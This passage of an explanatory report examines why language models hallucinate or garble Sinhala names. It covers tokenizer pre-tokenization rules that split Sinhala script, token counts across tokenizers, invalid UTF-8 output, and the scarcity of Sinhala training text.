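The researchers then had eight translation systems translate 1,485 Sinhala sentences each. The detector flagged 51 translations (3%) from the smaller of two systems in Meta's NLLB family, 70 (5%) from the larger, and 433 (29%) from OPUS-MT. Nobody checked the flagged translations, so these percentages are not hallucination rates. In earlier tests, the detector had wrongly flagged 4.5% of correct translations, which would be about 67 out of 1,485. False alarms alone could therefore explain the flags for both NLLB systems. The NLLB systems may also have had an advantage, since the sentences come from a cleaned part of the NLLB project's own data and could have been in their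 training text.

False alarms at that rate cannot explain OPUS-MT's 433 flags. But the detector also sometimes flags a harmless synonym, such as "said" for "stated". Spoken Sinhala often leaves out the subject of a sentence, so the detector can also flag the "he" or "they" that an English translation must add. OPUS-MT probably hallucinates more than NLLB, but how much more is unknown.

Translation into Sinhala is closer to the problem of invented names in Sinhala text, because the model has to write Sinhala. *EnSiTa* (2026) tested translation systems between English, Sinhala and Tamil after training them on texts from several fields. It scored them with chrF++, which measures how many short strings of characters and words a translation shares with a reference translation. The average score was 42.7 for translation into English, 37.9 into Tamil and 31.3 into Sinhala. These scores are hard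 to compare across languages because they depend partly on each language's spelling and word endings.

Complete training failures are a less ambiguous sign of trouble. After training, 73 versions of a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model still produced unusable text, and all 73 were translating into Sinhala. With the 4- and 12-billion-parameter Gemma models, the gap between Sinhala and Tamil nearly disappeared or reversed, though the researchers could test this only on government texts. Difficulty in writing Sinhala may therefore be mainly a problem of small models. *EnSiTa* does not count errors in names, so a lower score could come from wrong names, wrong endings or just different wording.

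### Local names and everyday Sinhala

Sayuru Bopitiya, a research engineer, argues in Cohere Labs' *Sinhala Is Not Just Low-Resource* (2026) that Sinhala lacks good tests as well as training text. More text might improve a model, but without suitable tests nobody would know which mistakes remained. Bopitiya wants tests that cover Sri Lankan places, names, administrative terms and public services, in the kinds of Sinhala that people actually type.

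Three of the essay's examples show how much written Sinhala varies. The first is a question about the weather in formal Sinhala. The second is the same question in Latin letters, "ada weather eka kohomada?", with the English word "weather". The third, "heta meeting ekata kalin summary eka denna", is a request for a summary before tomorrow's meeting and uses the English words "meeting" and "summary". A model that handles only formal Sinhala would fail at a very common way of writing the language.

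The essay is an argument without measurements, but the existing tests mostly support it. SinhalaMMLU uses the formal language of exams, and Global MMLU uses translated English. The election questions used simple language, but there were only 18. Some translation research has studied mixed Sinhala and English, but none of the tests described here measures whether models get Sri Lankan names right in such text.

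To fill this gap, Bopitiya suggests starting with 500 prompts from native speakers, covering formal, Latin-letter and mixed Sinhala, with notes on which answers are acceptable. Native speakers would then review the models' answers. Cohere Labs' essay also warns that confident, natural-sounding Sinhala can hide factual errors. Even a reviewer who speaks Sinhala would need a gazetteer to check whether an unfamiliar village exists.

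## How does a tokenizer cut up Sinhala text?

Kurunegala, a city in north-western Sri Lanka, is written කුරුණෑගල in Sinhala and has five syllables, roughly ku-ru-nae-ga-la. A tokenizer cuts this string of characters into pieces by a fixed rule, converts each piece into bytes, and then joins bytes into tokens. In some widely used tokenizers, the rule cuts the name into seven pieces, which no later step can rejoin.

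### Eight characters, 24 bytes

Sinhala script is an abugida: each consonant letter carries a built-in vowel, and writers add a vowel sign to change it. The letter ක is "ka" on its own and becomes කු, "ku", with the sign for "u". A reader sees one shape, but Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, encodes the letter and the vowel sign as two characters. It also classes vowel signs as marks rather than letters.

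Computers store these numbers as bytes, each of which has 256 possible values. UTF-8, the usual encoding, uses one byte for a plain Latin letter and three for a Sinhala character. "Kurunegala" therefore takes 10 bytes in Latin letters and 24 in Sinhala. The table writes each byte as two hexadecimal digits, and a dotted circle shows where the consonant goes.

| Character | Sound | Unicode category | Bytes |
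|---|---|---|---|
| ක | ka | letter | E0 B6 9A |
| ◌ු | u | mark | E0 B7 94 |
| ර | ra | letter | E0 B6 BB |
| ◌ු | u | mark | E0 B7 94 |
| ණ | na | letter | E0 B6 AB |
| ◌ෑ | long ae | mark | E0 B7 91 |
| ග | ga | letter | E0 B6 9C |
| ල | la | letter | E0 B6 BD |

In UTF-8, every character in the Sinhala block starts with the byte E0, followed by B6 or B7. These two bytes mainly identify the script, and the third byte carries most of the information about which character it is.

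### Where the rule cuts the name

Developers generally don't want a token to span several words, such as "the cat", so they first split the text by a fixed rule and let tokens form only within the resulting pieces. This first step is called pre-tokenization. The rule in GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, treats a word as an unbroken run of letters, with an optional space in front. Its central part is the regular expression `\p{L}+`, which means "one or more letters". This works well for English, but in Sinhala the run of letters ends at every vowel sign.

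The rules for many models are public. Glama hosts a copy of OpenAI's tokenizer file, and Docs.rs' *tiktoken 3.5.1*, the documentation for a software library, also lists the rules for Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. Working through them by hand gives these pieces for Kurunegala:

| Rule | Pieces | Number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | ක, ◌ු, ර, ◌ු, ණ, ◌ෑ, ගල | 7 |
| GPT-4, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and 3 | ක, ◌ුර, ◌ුණ, ◌ෑගල | 4 |
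| GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 | කුරුණෑගල | 1 |

GPT-4's rule also matches a run of letters, but it allows one character of another kind before the run. That character is usually a space or an opening quotation mark, but it can also be a vowel sign. The rule therefore separates the "u" of "ku" from its consonant and attaches it to the next one, producing a piece made of "u" and "ra", a division no Sinhala reader would make. Llama-3.3-70B, which gave the wrong county seats in Hindi and Bengali, uses this rule, but that doesn't show that the rule caused its mistakes.

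GPT-4o's rule accepts marks as well as letters, so the name stays whole. In simplified form, the rule replaces `\p{L}+` with `[\p{L}\p{M}]+`, where M stands for marks.

Velayuthan and Sarveswaran (2024), in *Egalitarian Language Representation in Language Models*, ran the actual software on the Sinhala greeting "ayubowan!" and got the same kinds of cuts. GPT-2's rule split it into six pieces, and the rule in GPT-4 and Llama 3 split it into four. Both rules put the word's last sign, which silences the vowel of the final "n", in a piece with the exclamation mark.

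### Merging bytes into tokens

Most large language models use tokens built by byte-pair encoding (BPE). Byte-level BPE starts with a vocabulary of 256 tokens, one for each possible byte. The software counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in a large sample of text and makes the most frequent pair into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers chose, about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2 and 200,000 for GPT-4o. To tokenize new text, the software starts from the bytes and applies the same merges in the order it learned them.

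Suppose a tokenizer with GPT-2's rule had learned from plenty of Sinhala. One merge might join the bytes E0 and B6, and a later one might add 9A to form ක. Once each character had its own token, Kurunegala would have gone from 24 tokens to 8. Only one more merge would then be possible, between ග and ල, because they are the only neighbours in the same piece, so the name would stay at seven tokens. The syllable කු could never become a single token, because the rule separates ක from its vowel sign in every word of the sample. With GPT-4o's rule, merging could continue until the whole name was one token.

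Velayuthan and Sarveswaran noted in 2024 that pre-tokenization limits how long a token can be. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*, turned this into a simple theorem. For any text s, let P(s) be the number of pieces after pre-tokenization and T(s) the number of tokens that BPE finally produces. Then

T(s) ≥ P(s).

Every piece contains at least one byte, so it starts as at least one token. A merge replaces two neighbouring tokens in the same piece with one, so it cannot leave a piece with no tokens or join two pieces. The text therefore ends up with at least one token per piece, regardless of the size of the vocabulary or the amount of Sinhala in the sample.

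The merging method matters much less than the rule for first splitting the text. Velayuthan and Sarveswaran trained three kinds of tokenizer, including BPE, on 150,000 Tamil sentences. When they split the text only at spaces, all three averaged more than four characters per token. With GPT-2's rule, all three did about equally badly, and BPE averaged no more than 1.36 characters per token.

### The lowest possible count for Sinhala

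The theorem requires only the rule and some text, so anyone can calculate the lowest possible token count for a language without training a tokenizer. Regmi and colleagues did this for 26 languages, using translations of the same sentences. They report the minimum as fertility, the average number of tokens per space-separated word. Their letters-only column uses GPT-2's rule, and the other column uses the same rule with marks allowed.

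| Language | Letters only | Letters and marks |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.30 | 1.12 |
| Sinhala | 4.12 | 1.27 |
| Tamil | 6.76 | 1.19 |
| Malayalam | 7.34 | 1.26 |

A tokenizer with GPT-2's rule must therefore use at least 4.12 tokens for an average Sinhala word in these sentences. The two rules give identical results for languages in the Latin alphabet. Tamil's figure of 6.76 is higher than Sinhala's 4.12 mostly because Tamil words are longer. The letters-only rule makes 73 pieces per 100 characters in Tamil and 65 in Sinhala, a much smaller difference.

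Real tokenizers can come close to these minimums. Regmi and colleagues trained letters-only tokenizers for Hindi, Bengali, Nepali, Tamil and Malayalam, and all five came within 2.2% of the minimum. They did not train one for Sinhala.

The minimum of 4.12 tokens per word applies to GPT-2's letters-only rule. GPT-4's version makes fewer cuts, so its minimum is lower. Velayuthan and Sarveswaran found that GPT-2's rule cuts Sinhala text into pieces averaging 1.55 characters, compared with 2.16 for the rule in GPT-4 and Llama 3. Scaling 4.12 by the ratio of these averages gives a minimum of about 3 tokens per word for the GPT-4 version. The difference between the rules also explains why Llama 3 uses 3.76 tokens per Nepali word in Regmi and colleagues' results, which is below their letters-only minimum of 4.67. They calculated that minimum for GPT-2's rule, while Llama 3 uses the GPT-4 version.

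Even with marks allowed, the minimum stays above one token per word because punctuation and numbers form separate pieces. Sinhala also writes some consonant clusters, including the "Sr" in "Sri Lanka", with an invisible character called the zero-width joiner. Unicode classes the joiner as neither a letter nor a mark, so even GPT-4o's rule cuts "Sri" in two. This may be why Sinhala's minimum of 1.27 is slightly higher than that of any other abugida language in the comparison for which Regmi and colleagues could count words.

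### How common is the letters-only rule?

Regmi and colleagues also examined 3,479 repositories of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Each repository holds one model or one version of a model. Among the 1,345 text-generation repositories whose rule they could classify, 63.3% had a letters-only rule, and these accounted for 72.5% of downloads. Many repositories contain copies of the same tokenizer, so they also counted each distinct tokenizer file once, and 52.9% of those files had a letters-only rule.

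Most of these developers probably never chose the rule. Hugging Face's software for byte-level tokenizers applies GPT-2's rule unless the developer turns it off, and later models often copy an earlier model's tokenizer settings.

In the full set of repositories, GPT-4's milder version is more common than GPT-2's original. Among the most frequent letters-only patterns, Regmi and colleagues list 756 repositories with GPT-4's version and 325 with GPT-2's. For most letters-only models, the minimum in Sinhala is therefore about 3 tokens per word instead of 4.12.

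A high share of downloads does not mean that most users are affected, since the rule does no harm to English. The survey also leaves out repositories that require permission to download. Some developers have already fixed the rule. Qwen3's version accepts only letters, while the newer Qwen3.5's also accepts marks. OpenAI had made the same fix by 2024, when it released GPT-4o.

### How many tokens does Sinhala take in practice?

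The best direct token counts for Sinhala come from *Separate Before You Compress* (Darshana, 2026). Darshana ran three existing tokenizers on about 5.2 million words of Sinhala, mostly from the web, and on Hindi and English text from similar sources. The paper mainly proposes a new tokenizer, but others can easily repeat its counts for the existing ones. The table gives tokens per word, with characters per token in the last column.

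| Tokenizer | Sinhala | Hindi | English | Characters per token, Sinhala |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.32 | 1.62 | 1.36 | 1.85 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.48 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 1.77 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 5.58 | 2.79 | 1.45 | 1.10 |

All three need about twice as many tokens for a Sinhala word as for a Hindi one. The name "Sri Lanka", in the form Darshana tested, takes 4 tokens in GPT-4o, 7 in Llama 4 Scout and 13 in DeepSeek V3.

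Other sources give figures that look far worse. De Silva's survey of Sinhala language tools cites a comparison of 17 tokenizers by Petrov and colleagues, in which most scored between 8.83 and 12.86 for Sinhala. Each score, which De Silva calls a "tokenisation length", is the number of tokens in a Sinhala text divided by the number in its English translation, not the number of tokens per word. It therefore also depends on how well the tokenizer handles English.

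One measure can be roughly converted into the other. Velayuthan and Sarveswaran's test sentences have about 4% fewer words in Sinhala than in English, so GPT-4o's 3.32 tokens per Sinhala word and 1.36 per English word correspond to a ratio of about 2.3, far below 8.83. A Sinhala word averages about 17 bytes, counting the space before it. A tokenizer that used one token for each byte of Sinhala, and about 1.3 tokens per English word, would have a ratio between 12 and 13. The worst tokenizers in the comparison must therefore have learned almost no Sinhala merges.

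Three of the 17 did much better. CANINE, which works on characters instead of learned tokens, had a ratio of 1.00, and the multilingual models mBART50 and mT5 had 1.35 and 1.66. However, Regmi and colleagues found that mT5's tokenizer deletes zero-width joiners, so it can't reproduce the standard spelling of "Sri".

The text tested also changes the result, even when two studies use the same measure. GPT-4o's tokenizer used 1.36 tokens per English word in Darshana's test but 1.23 in Regmi and colleagues', so differences of 10% between studies mean little. The difference between GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 in Sinhala is much larger, and Darshana measured both on the same text.

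### Too few Sinhala tokens

The letters-only rule cannot explain the counts in Darshana's table, because none of the three tokenizers uses it. According to Docs.rs, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 use rules that accept marks. Llama 4 Scout must use such a rule too, since its tokens in Darshana's examples include a consonant together with the sign that follows it. All three still produce far more than the minimum of 1.27 tokens per word.

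The likely reason is that their vocabularies contain few Sinhala tokens. BPE adds whichever pair is most frequent in the whole sample, and developers usually stop after a fixed number of merges. If a sample had one Sinhala word for every 1,000 English words, and the syllable "ku" occurred in one Sinhala word out of 50, "ku" would appear once for every 50,000 English words, about as often as a fairly rare English word. BPE would add thousands of English letter combinations first, and the vocabulary might be full before BPE added "ku".

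GPT-4o's vocabulary seems to fit this description. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (Shravan, 2026) counts 289 Sinhala tokens among the 200,019 in GPT-4o's vocabulary, compared with 1,561 for Thai and 1,722 for Greek. The true numbers may be higher, because the paper's counts for the scripts it removed from the vocabulary add up to 38,345 tokens, but reaching the reduced size it gives would have required removing 68,947.

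Even twice as many tokens would be too few to cover Sinhala well. Sinhala has about 80 characters in regular use. If each has a token, about 200 of the 289 remain for longer sequences. But 41 consonants and 17 vowel signs can form almost 700 two-character syllables, not counting consonant clusters or whole words. Many of these syllables are rare, but the common ones alone could use up most of the remaining tokens. A comment in OpenAI's tokenizer file reads, "I think you can allocate tokens more efficiently across languages."

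DeepSeek V3 cuts Sinhala into even smaller pieces, averaging 1.10 characters per token, and some characters don't have a token of their own. In Darshana's example of the word for "grammar", it splits the letter ණ into two fragments, neither of which is a character. Kurunegala contains the same letter, so DeepSeek V3 probably splits it there too, despite a rule that leaves the name whole.

At the extreme, a tokenizer has no tokens at all for a script. Shravan found that one of Mistral's tokenizers has none for Odia, an Indian language with its own script, so it must spell each Odia character as three separate bytes and averages 18.18 tokens per Odia word. Shravan's own tokenizer, designed for Indian languages, does well in Odia but leaves Sinhala in a similar position. To make room, Shravan deleted GPT-4o's tokens for Sinhala, Chinese, Arabic, Russian and other scripts outside the project's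 scope.

More Sinhala in the sample would ease this shortage of tokens if the pre-tokenization rule accepts marks. With GPT-2's rule, it would help only until the count approached 4.12. Regmi and colleagues confirmed such a limit for Nepali by varying the share of Nepali in the sample.

### Cost, context and training

Companies usually charge for access to their models by the token, so at GPT-4o's ratio of 2.3, processing a Sinhala document costs about 2.3 times as much as processing its English translation. A Sinhala answer also takes longer to generate than an English one with the same content, because it has more tokens.

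The context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, is also limited in tokens. A window of 100,000 tokens holds about 73,000 English words but only about 30,000 Sinhala words with GPT-4o's tokenizer, and about 18,000 Sinhala words with DeepSeek V3's. A user who supplies a long Sinhala report so that the model can look up names in it will reach the limit much sooner than with the same report in English.

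The tokenizer also affects how much text a training budget covers. A billion tokens of Sinhala contain about 300 million words with GPT-4o's tokenizer and 180 million with DeepSeek V3's, so a model trained on that many tokens sees 40% less text with DeepSeek's. The model misses out on text only if the budget is too small to cover all the available Sinhala. Otherwise, the developer can still use all of it, but needs more computing power with a poor tokenizer.

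## How could fragmentation lead to an invented name?

With GPT-2's pre-tokenization rule, a model has to write Kurunegala in at least seven pieces. If it chose each piece correctly 98% of the time, it would get the whole name right 87% of the time (0.98⁷), compared with 96% for a two-piece name (0.98²). On this simple argument, fragmentation causes wrong names because each extra piece is another chance of error.

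People have used the same reasoning against language models in general. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, cite a version by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which a 1% error rate per token leaves only 37% of 100-token answers fully correct. They reject it because some tokens are much harder to choose than others. Once a model has written "Kurunega", there is little left to decide. They propose two error rates instead of one:

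P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

Here n is the number of tokens, k is the number of "key" tokens that involve a real decision, and e_key and e_non are the error rates for key tokens and other tokens. Suppose a name has one key token with an error rate of 10%, and every other token has an error rate of 0.1%. The model then gets a two-token name right 89.9% of the time and a seven-token name right 89.5% of the time. Those rates are made up for illustration, and Arbuzov and colleagues admit that nobody has measured real ones together on a single test.

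Some direct evidence suggests that errors are spread unevenly. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models that write one byte at a time and found that many bytes were almost certain given the preceding text, with uncertainty concentrated near the boundaries of word-like units. By contrast, in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022), GPT-2's errors grew faster with sentence length than a constant error per token would predict. But a longer sentence also has more content to get wrong, while cutting the same name into more pieces adds no content.

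### Does splitting a name change its probability?

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a sequence of tokens is the product of each token's probability given the ones before it:

P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Suppose a model gives the answer Kurunegala a probability of 87% and Mahanuwara, the Sinhala name for Kandy, 13%. If each name is one token, those are the tokens' probabilities. If the tokenizer splits both names into characters, the model can give 87% to ක and 13% to ම as the first character, and 100% to each character after that. Kurunegala still has a probability of 87%, but the model now takes eight steps to generate it.

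*Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models* (Phan, Havasi and colleagues, 2024) shows more generally that a model trained on tokens is statistically equivalent to one that works without them. However, the tokenizer must preserve the text. *The Foundations of Tokenization* (2024) states formally that cutting texts into tokens and joining them again must leave the probabilities of the texts unchanged. A tokenizer that deletes the joiner in "Sri", as mT5's does, fails this condition for standard Sinhala spelling.

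So a perfectly trained model would give a name the same probability however the tokenizer split it. This refutes the simple argument, but it doesn't show that fragmentation is harmless. As *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out, the chain rule concerns what a next-token model can express. A real model has limited text, size and computing power, so fragmentation can do harm if it makes the pieces harder to learn.

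Wang and colleagues' results with byte models suggest that fragmentation makes learning require more computing but doesn't prevent it. Their byte models predicted text better than ordinary models with the same number of parameters, but worse than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computing. The comparison somewhat favors the byte models, because they had two training aids that the ordinary models lacked.

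Splitting can also change the answer even when each full name keeps the same probability. Many systems always pick the most probable next token, which is called greedy decoding. Suppose the right answer is Kurunegala and the model gives it 40%, with 20% each for Mahanuwara, Matara and Matale. If each town is one token, greedy decoding picks Kurunegala. But the other three all start with ම in Sinhala, so if the tokens are single characters, ම has a probability of 60% and the model writes one of the wrong towns. This error would be a misplaced entity, since all four towns exist. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens in Sinhala.

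A different problem arises when a prompt stops partway through what would normally be a single token. Phan and colleagues prove that more training does not remove the resulting bias. In *Are you going to finish that?* (2026), a model's accuracy on Chinese text fell from 94% to 16% when the prompt ended at a word boundary that was not a token boundary. Removing the last token and letting the model rewrite it raised accuracy to 98%. This matters mainly for software that completes half-typed text, because in a chat a marker normally separates the user's question from the answer.

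### Pieces with little meaning

The English token "Texas" carries a lot of information, while the Sinhala vowel sign for "u" carries almost none because it occurs in thousands of unrelated words. A model has to combine several such pieces before it can recognise a name, and it may do this badly for names that were rare in its training text.

Models can do much of this recombining, at least in English. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models questions split into single characters instead of the usual whole words. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two tests of factual knowledge.

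| Model | TriviaQA, normal tokens | TriviaQA, characters | WikidataQA, normal tokens | WikidataQA, characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 70.0 | 66.2 | 81.2 | 72.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.6 | 63.0 | 78.6 | 60.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 70.0 | 35.2 | 73.2 | 41.0 |

Qwen lost only a few points on TriviaQA, while OLMo lost half its score. Splitting text into short pieces can therefore interfere with finding a fact, but how much depends heavily on the model.

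It is hard to say whether Sinhala would fare better or worse than English did in this experiment. The models were never trained on English split into characters, whereas a given Sinhala word is always split the same way. But they had already learned the English words well from ordinary text. Zheng and colleagues also changed only how the question was split, and the models mostly wrote their answers in normal tokens. The experiment therefore supports a link between fragmentation and misreading a name, but it doesn't test whether fragmentation makes a model write a name incorrectly.

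However, when questions were split into single characters, models that had been pre-trained but not yet trained to follow instructions wrote misspelled English such as "Yoou" and "haviin". Zheng and colleagues argue that these models treated the odd tokens as spelling mistakes and imitated them. That explanation doesn't easily apply to Sinhala, where short tokens are normal.

### Real syllables, false name

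If a name is a single token, a model can put it in the wrong place but can't misspell it or combine it with another name. If the name is split into several tokens, the model can join the start of one name to the end of another. For example, a model that mixed up the names of the Sri Lankan towns Kurunegala and Kuruwita might produce "Kurunewita", a plausible name invented for this example. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes how a model continues from its own mistaken text, so after one wrong token, the rest of the name may fit the error.

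English names run the same risk whenever they take more than one token, but Sinhala names are split into more tokens, which gives a model more chances to choose a wrong one. The mistakes are also hard to see in Sinhala script, because almost any consonant with any vowel sign makes a pronounceable syllable. For example, the letters ක and ග differ only in their third byte (9A and 9C), so a model that writes single bytes can turn Kurunegala into "Gurunegala" by getting one byte wrong.

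Something similar happens in East Asian scripts. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Moon, Oba and colleagues (2026) trained a 355-million-parameter model on English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Its vocabulary was so small that it had to write rarer characters byte by byte. When given a sentence that broke off partway through a character, the model completed the character correctly 60.3% of the time. Many of its errors were valid characters, sometimes similar in shape or meaning to the right one.

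In 51 of the failures, the model gave the correct character a higher total probability than the one it wrote. Greedy decoding had led it to the wrong character one byte at a time, much as in the example of the four towns.

Larger open models did much worse on the same task. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters got 1% right, and Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion got 0.5%. Moon and colleagues think models with large vocabularies are trained too little on writing bytes. The test probably exaggerates the problem, though, since these models have single tokens for many of the characters and would seldom begin writing those characters in bytes on their own.

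Fragmentation therefore plausibly leads to false but pronounceable Sinhala names. Nobody appears to have counted such names or checked whether they become rarer with a better tokenizer.

### Are the pieces undertrained?

Some tokens make a model behave strangely because they rarely appeared in its training text. A famous example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", which is a single token in the GPT-2 tokenizer. Developers often build the tokenizer from one collection of text and train the model on another, so a string that was common in the first can be missing from the second. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) searched a wide range of models for these tokens. They picked out suspicious tokens using the numbers that represent them inside the model, then checked whether the model could repeat them. The confirmed cases typically made up 0.1 to 1% of the vocabulary.

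Most of Land and Bartolo's examples of undertrained tokens are long strings, such as parts of usernames and computer code. By contrast, the tokens in fragmented Sinhala are short and very common. Land and Bartolo did not test tokens that contain only part of a character, but a newer estimate suggests that single bytes are not undertrained.

Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, ran 540 megabytes of public text through the tokenizer of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 and counted the single-byte tokens. They scaled the counts up to 36 trillion tokens, the reported size of the training text for the earlier Qwen3. At that scale, the median byte used in non-Latin characters would appear about 700 million times as a separate token. E0, the first byte of every Sinhala character, is probably rare as a separate token only because the tokenizer usually merges it with the next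 byte. In four models, the only bytes whose internal numbers looked untrained were the 13 that can't occur in valid UTF-8, which is consistent with these estimates.

However, the byte 9A also occurs in Chinese, Korean and Hindi characters, so most of those appearances don't help the model learn Sinhala. To write a Sinhala name, the model needs to have been trained on the bytes in the right order, which depends on how much Sinhala its training text contains.

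Models vary widely in how often they process Sinhala as single bytes. Zhang and colleagues found that single bytes made up 4.5% of the tokens in Sinhala web text with Qwen3.8's tokenizer, 45% with MiniMax-M3.1-Flash's and 93% with MiniCPM5-2B's. Any harm from splitting characters should therefore be much worse in MiniCPM5-2B than in Qwen3.8.

### Output that is not valid text

A model that writes characters in parts can also fail to finish one. Firestone, Ugare and colleagues (2025) prove in *UTF-8 Plumbing* that if a vocabulary has even one token that is not valid UTF-8 by itself, some sequences of its tokens will also be invalid. GPT, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models all have such tokens. If DeepSeek V3 wrote the first part of ණ and then a space, the bytes before the space would not form a character, and most software would show a replacement symbol such as "�".

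Software can cause the same damage even when the model makes no mistake. Firestone and colleagues give the example of the Sanskrit word "agnimīḷe", which one of OpenAI's tokenizers splits into 12 tokens. If a program converts the first five tokens to text and then the other seven, it loses the "n", because the break between the two groups falls inside that letter. Several widely used programs for running models had bugs of this kind when they displayed text as it arrived.

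A reader who sees a replacement symbol can at least tell that something went wrong. If the program silently deletes the broken bytes, the result can look like a real word. Kurunegala without its last letter, ල, is "Kurunega", which is well-formed Sinhala.

The proof shows that invalid output is possible, not that it is common. In *Bit-level BPE* (2025), small translation models often produced invalid bytes, and did so more in Korean than in Japanese. Moon and colleagues' model wrote valid bytes reliably only after about 4.2 billion tokens of training, twice as many as it took for its general text prediction to level off. No comparable figures seem to exist for Sinhala. A model trained on trillions of tokens has probably learned the rules of UTF-8, but it may still break them in a script it rarely writes.

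### The same phrase with two tokenizations

*Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a direct test of fragmentation. The researchers kept the phrase the same and changed only how it was split into tokens, so neither the subject nor the amount of training text could explain a difference.

The researchers paired tokens that each contain part of a character, so that together they form whole characters. One pair forms the Hindi letter ट followed by the Chinese character 能. The first token holds two of the Hindi letter's three bytes, and the second holds the remaining byte and the whole Chinese character. The researchers chose pairs that mix scripts because the two tokens would almost never appear together in a model's training text. They also avoided undertrained tokens by using only the better-trained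 half of each vocabulary.

Each of the five models then had four chances to repeat a phrase, for example when asked to define it or copy it exactly. Jang and colleagues counted a hallucination only if the model failed all four times. They repeated the test with the same phrases cut between characters, and with comparison phrases built from similarly well-trained tokens that contain only whole characters. The table shows how often each model failed.

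| Model | Cut inside a character | Same phrases, cut between characters | Comparison phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 48% | 5% | 0% |
| EXAONE 3.0 (7.8B) | 77% | 50% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 (32B) | 33% | 12% | 0% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command-R | 49% | 55% | 8% |

Four of the five models did much better when the cuts fell between characters. Command-R did slightly worse, and the researchers could not explain why. Cutting between characters used more tokens, so where the cuts fall can matter more than how many there are. This is further evidence against the idea that errors simply grow with the number of pieces.

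The test shows that an awkward cut can stop a model from copying text in its prompt, but it is only partly relevant to ordinary Sinhala. DeepSeek V3 splits ණ into two parts that occur side by side whenever the letter does, so the model has seen that pair many times. Jang and colleagues chose pairs that a model had probably never seen. Many Sinhala tokens also contain only whole characters, even when the cut separates a vowel sign from its consonant. The test would apply most closely to a rare Sinhala name in a model that writes the script mostly in bytes.

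Jang and colleagues did not test models' factual accuracy. They sometimes saw models confidently explain terms that probably don't exist, but could not study this systematically, partly, they say, because models already make so many factual errors about ordinary words in low-resource languages that an extra effect would be hard to detect.

### Words in two scripts

Darshana suggests that fragmentation can lead to hallucination because it limits a model's understanding of the language. Darshana also proposes that poor tokenization, together with poor data, makes models mix scripts within a word. The paper tests neither hypothesis, though it gives two example words to support the second.

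One of the examples is पाසල, the Sinhala word "pāsala" (school) with its first syllable in Hindi letters. The model kept the sound but changed the script, so it may have learned that the Sinhala and Hindi letters for "pa" correspond, perhaps from words that the two languages share. A single wrong byte is an unlikely cause, because the letters differ in two bytes: the Sinhala one is E0 B6 B4 and the Hindi one is E0 A4 AA. Changing only B6 to A4 would give ऴ, a rare letter with a quite different sound.

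The tokenizer could still play a part. A model can change scripts only between tokens, so if "pāsala" were one token, the model could not write half of it in Hindi. Fragmentation lets the model switch scripts mid-word, but something else has to make the wrong script likely. A direct test would compare how often otherwise identical models with different tokenizers mix scripts.

### Which errors fit best?

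Malformed names are the errors that fragmentation could best explain. A wrong byte, a lost letter or a change of script can spoil a name that the model chose correctly, and these errors cannot happen inside a single token. Some damaged names would also count as invented, because a reader who sees "Gurunegala" may not realise which town the model meant. Blending names, as in "Kurunewita", is also a plausible source of invented names, but the evidence for it is weaker.

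Fragmentation less easily explains real names used in the wrong place, such as Albemarle given as the seat of Irion County. The tokenizer could have affected only which name the model chose, either by making "Irion" hard to recognise or by leading greedy decoding to the wrong first token.

*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) compares 49 models with various tokenizers on multiple-choice questions. It offers some evidence that changing the tokenizer mostly affects how likely a model is to respond with any of the listed options, and has less effect on which option it prefers. Each option had only one accepted spelling, so the comparison could not measure errors in writing a name, where fragmentation is most likely to matter.

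## How could scarce training text lead to an invented name?

A shortage of Sinhala text explains well-formed but wrong names more easily than fragmentation does. A model can't infer who founded a particular village school from general patterns, so if the answer wasn't in its training text, it can only guess or decline to answer.

### How much Sinhala text is there?

The largest public collections of web text have between half a billion and a billion words of Sinhala. *FineWeb2* (2025) has 512 million, about as many as in 5,000 long books. The collection described in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) has 796 million. The table compares word counts for six languages, in billions.

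| Language | FineWeb2 | HPLT |
|---|---|---|
| Sinhala | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Nepali | 1.64 | 1.13 |
| Icelandic | 1.70 | 1.54 |
| Tamil | 1.94 | 2.98 |
| Hindi | 11.17 | 8.64 |
| English | not included | 2,862 |

English has about 3,600 times as much text as Sinhala in HPLT. Even Icelandic, which has well under a million speakers, has two to three times as much text as Sinhala.

Sinhala makes up a tiny share of the multilingual collections. De Silva puts it at 0.01% of CulturaX, another large web collection, compared with 0.07% for Tamil and 45.13% for English. *NSINA* (2024), which introduces a corpus of Sinhala news, reports 2.6 gigabytes of Sinhala in an older collection, OSCAR 23.01, and gives its share only as less than 1%. At 17 bytes per word, that is roughly 150 million words out of about 1.1 trillion, so the actual share is also close to 0.01%.

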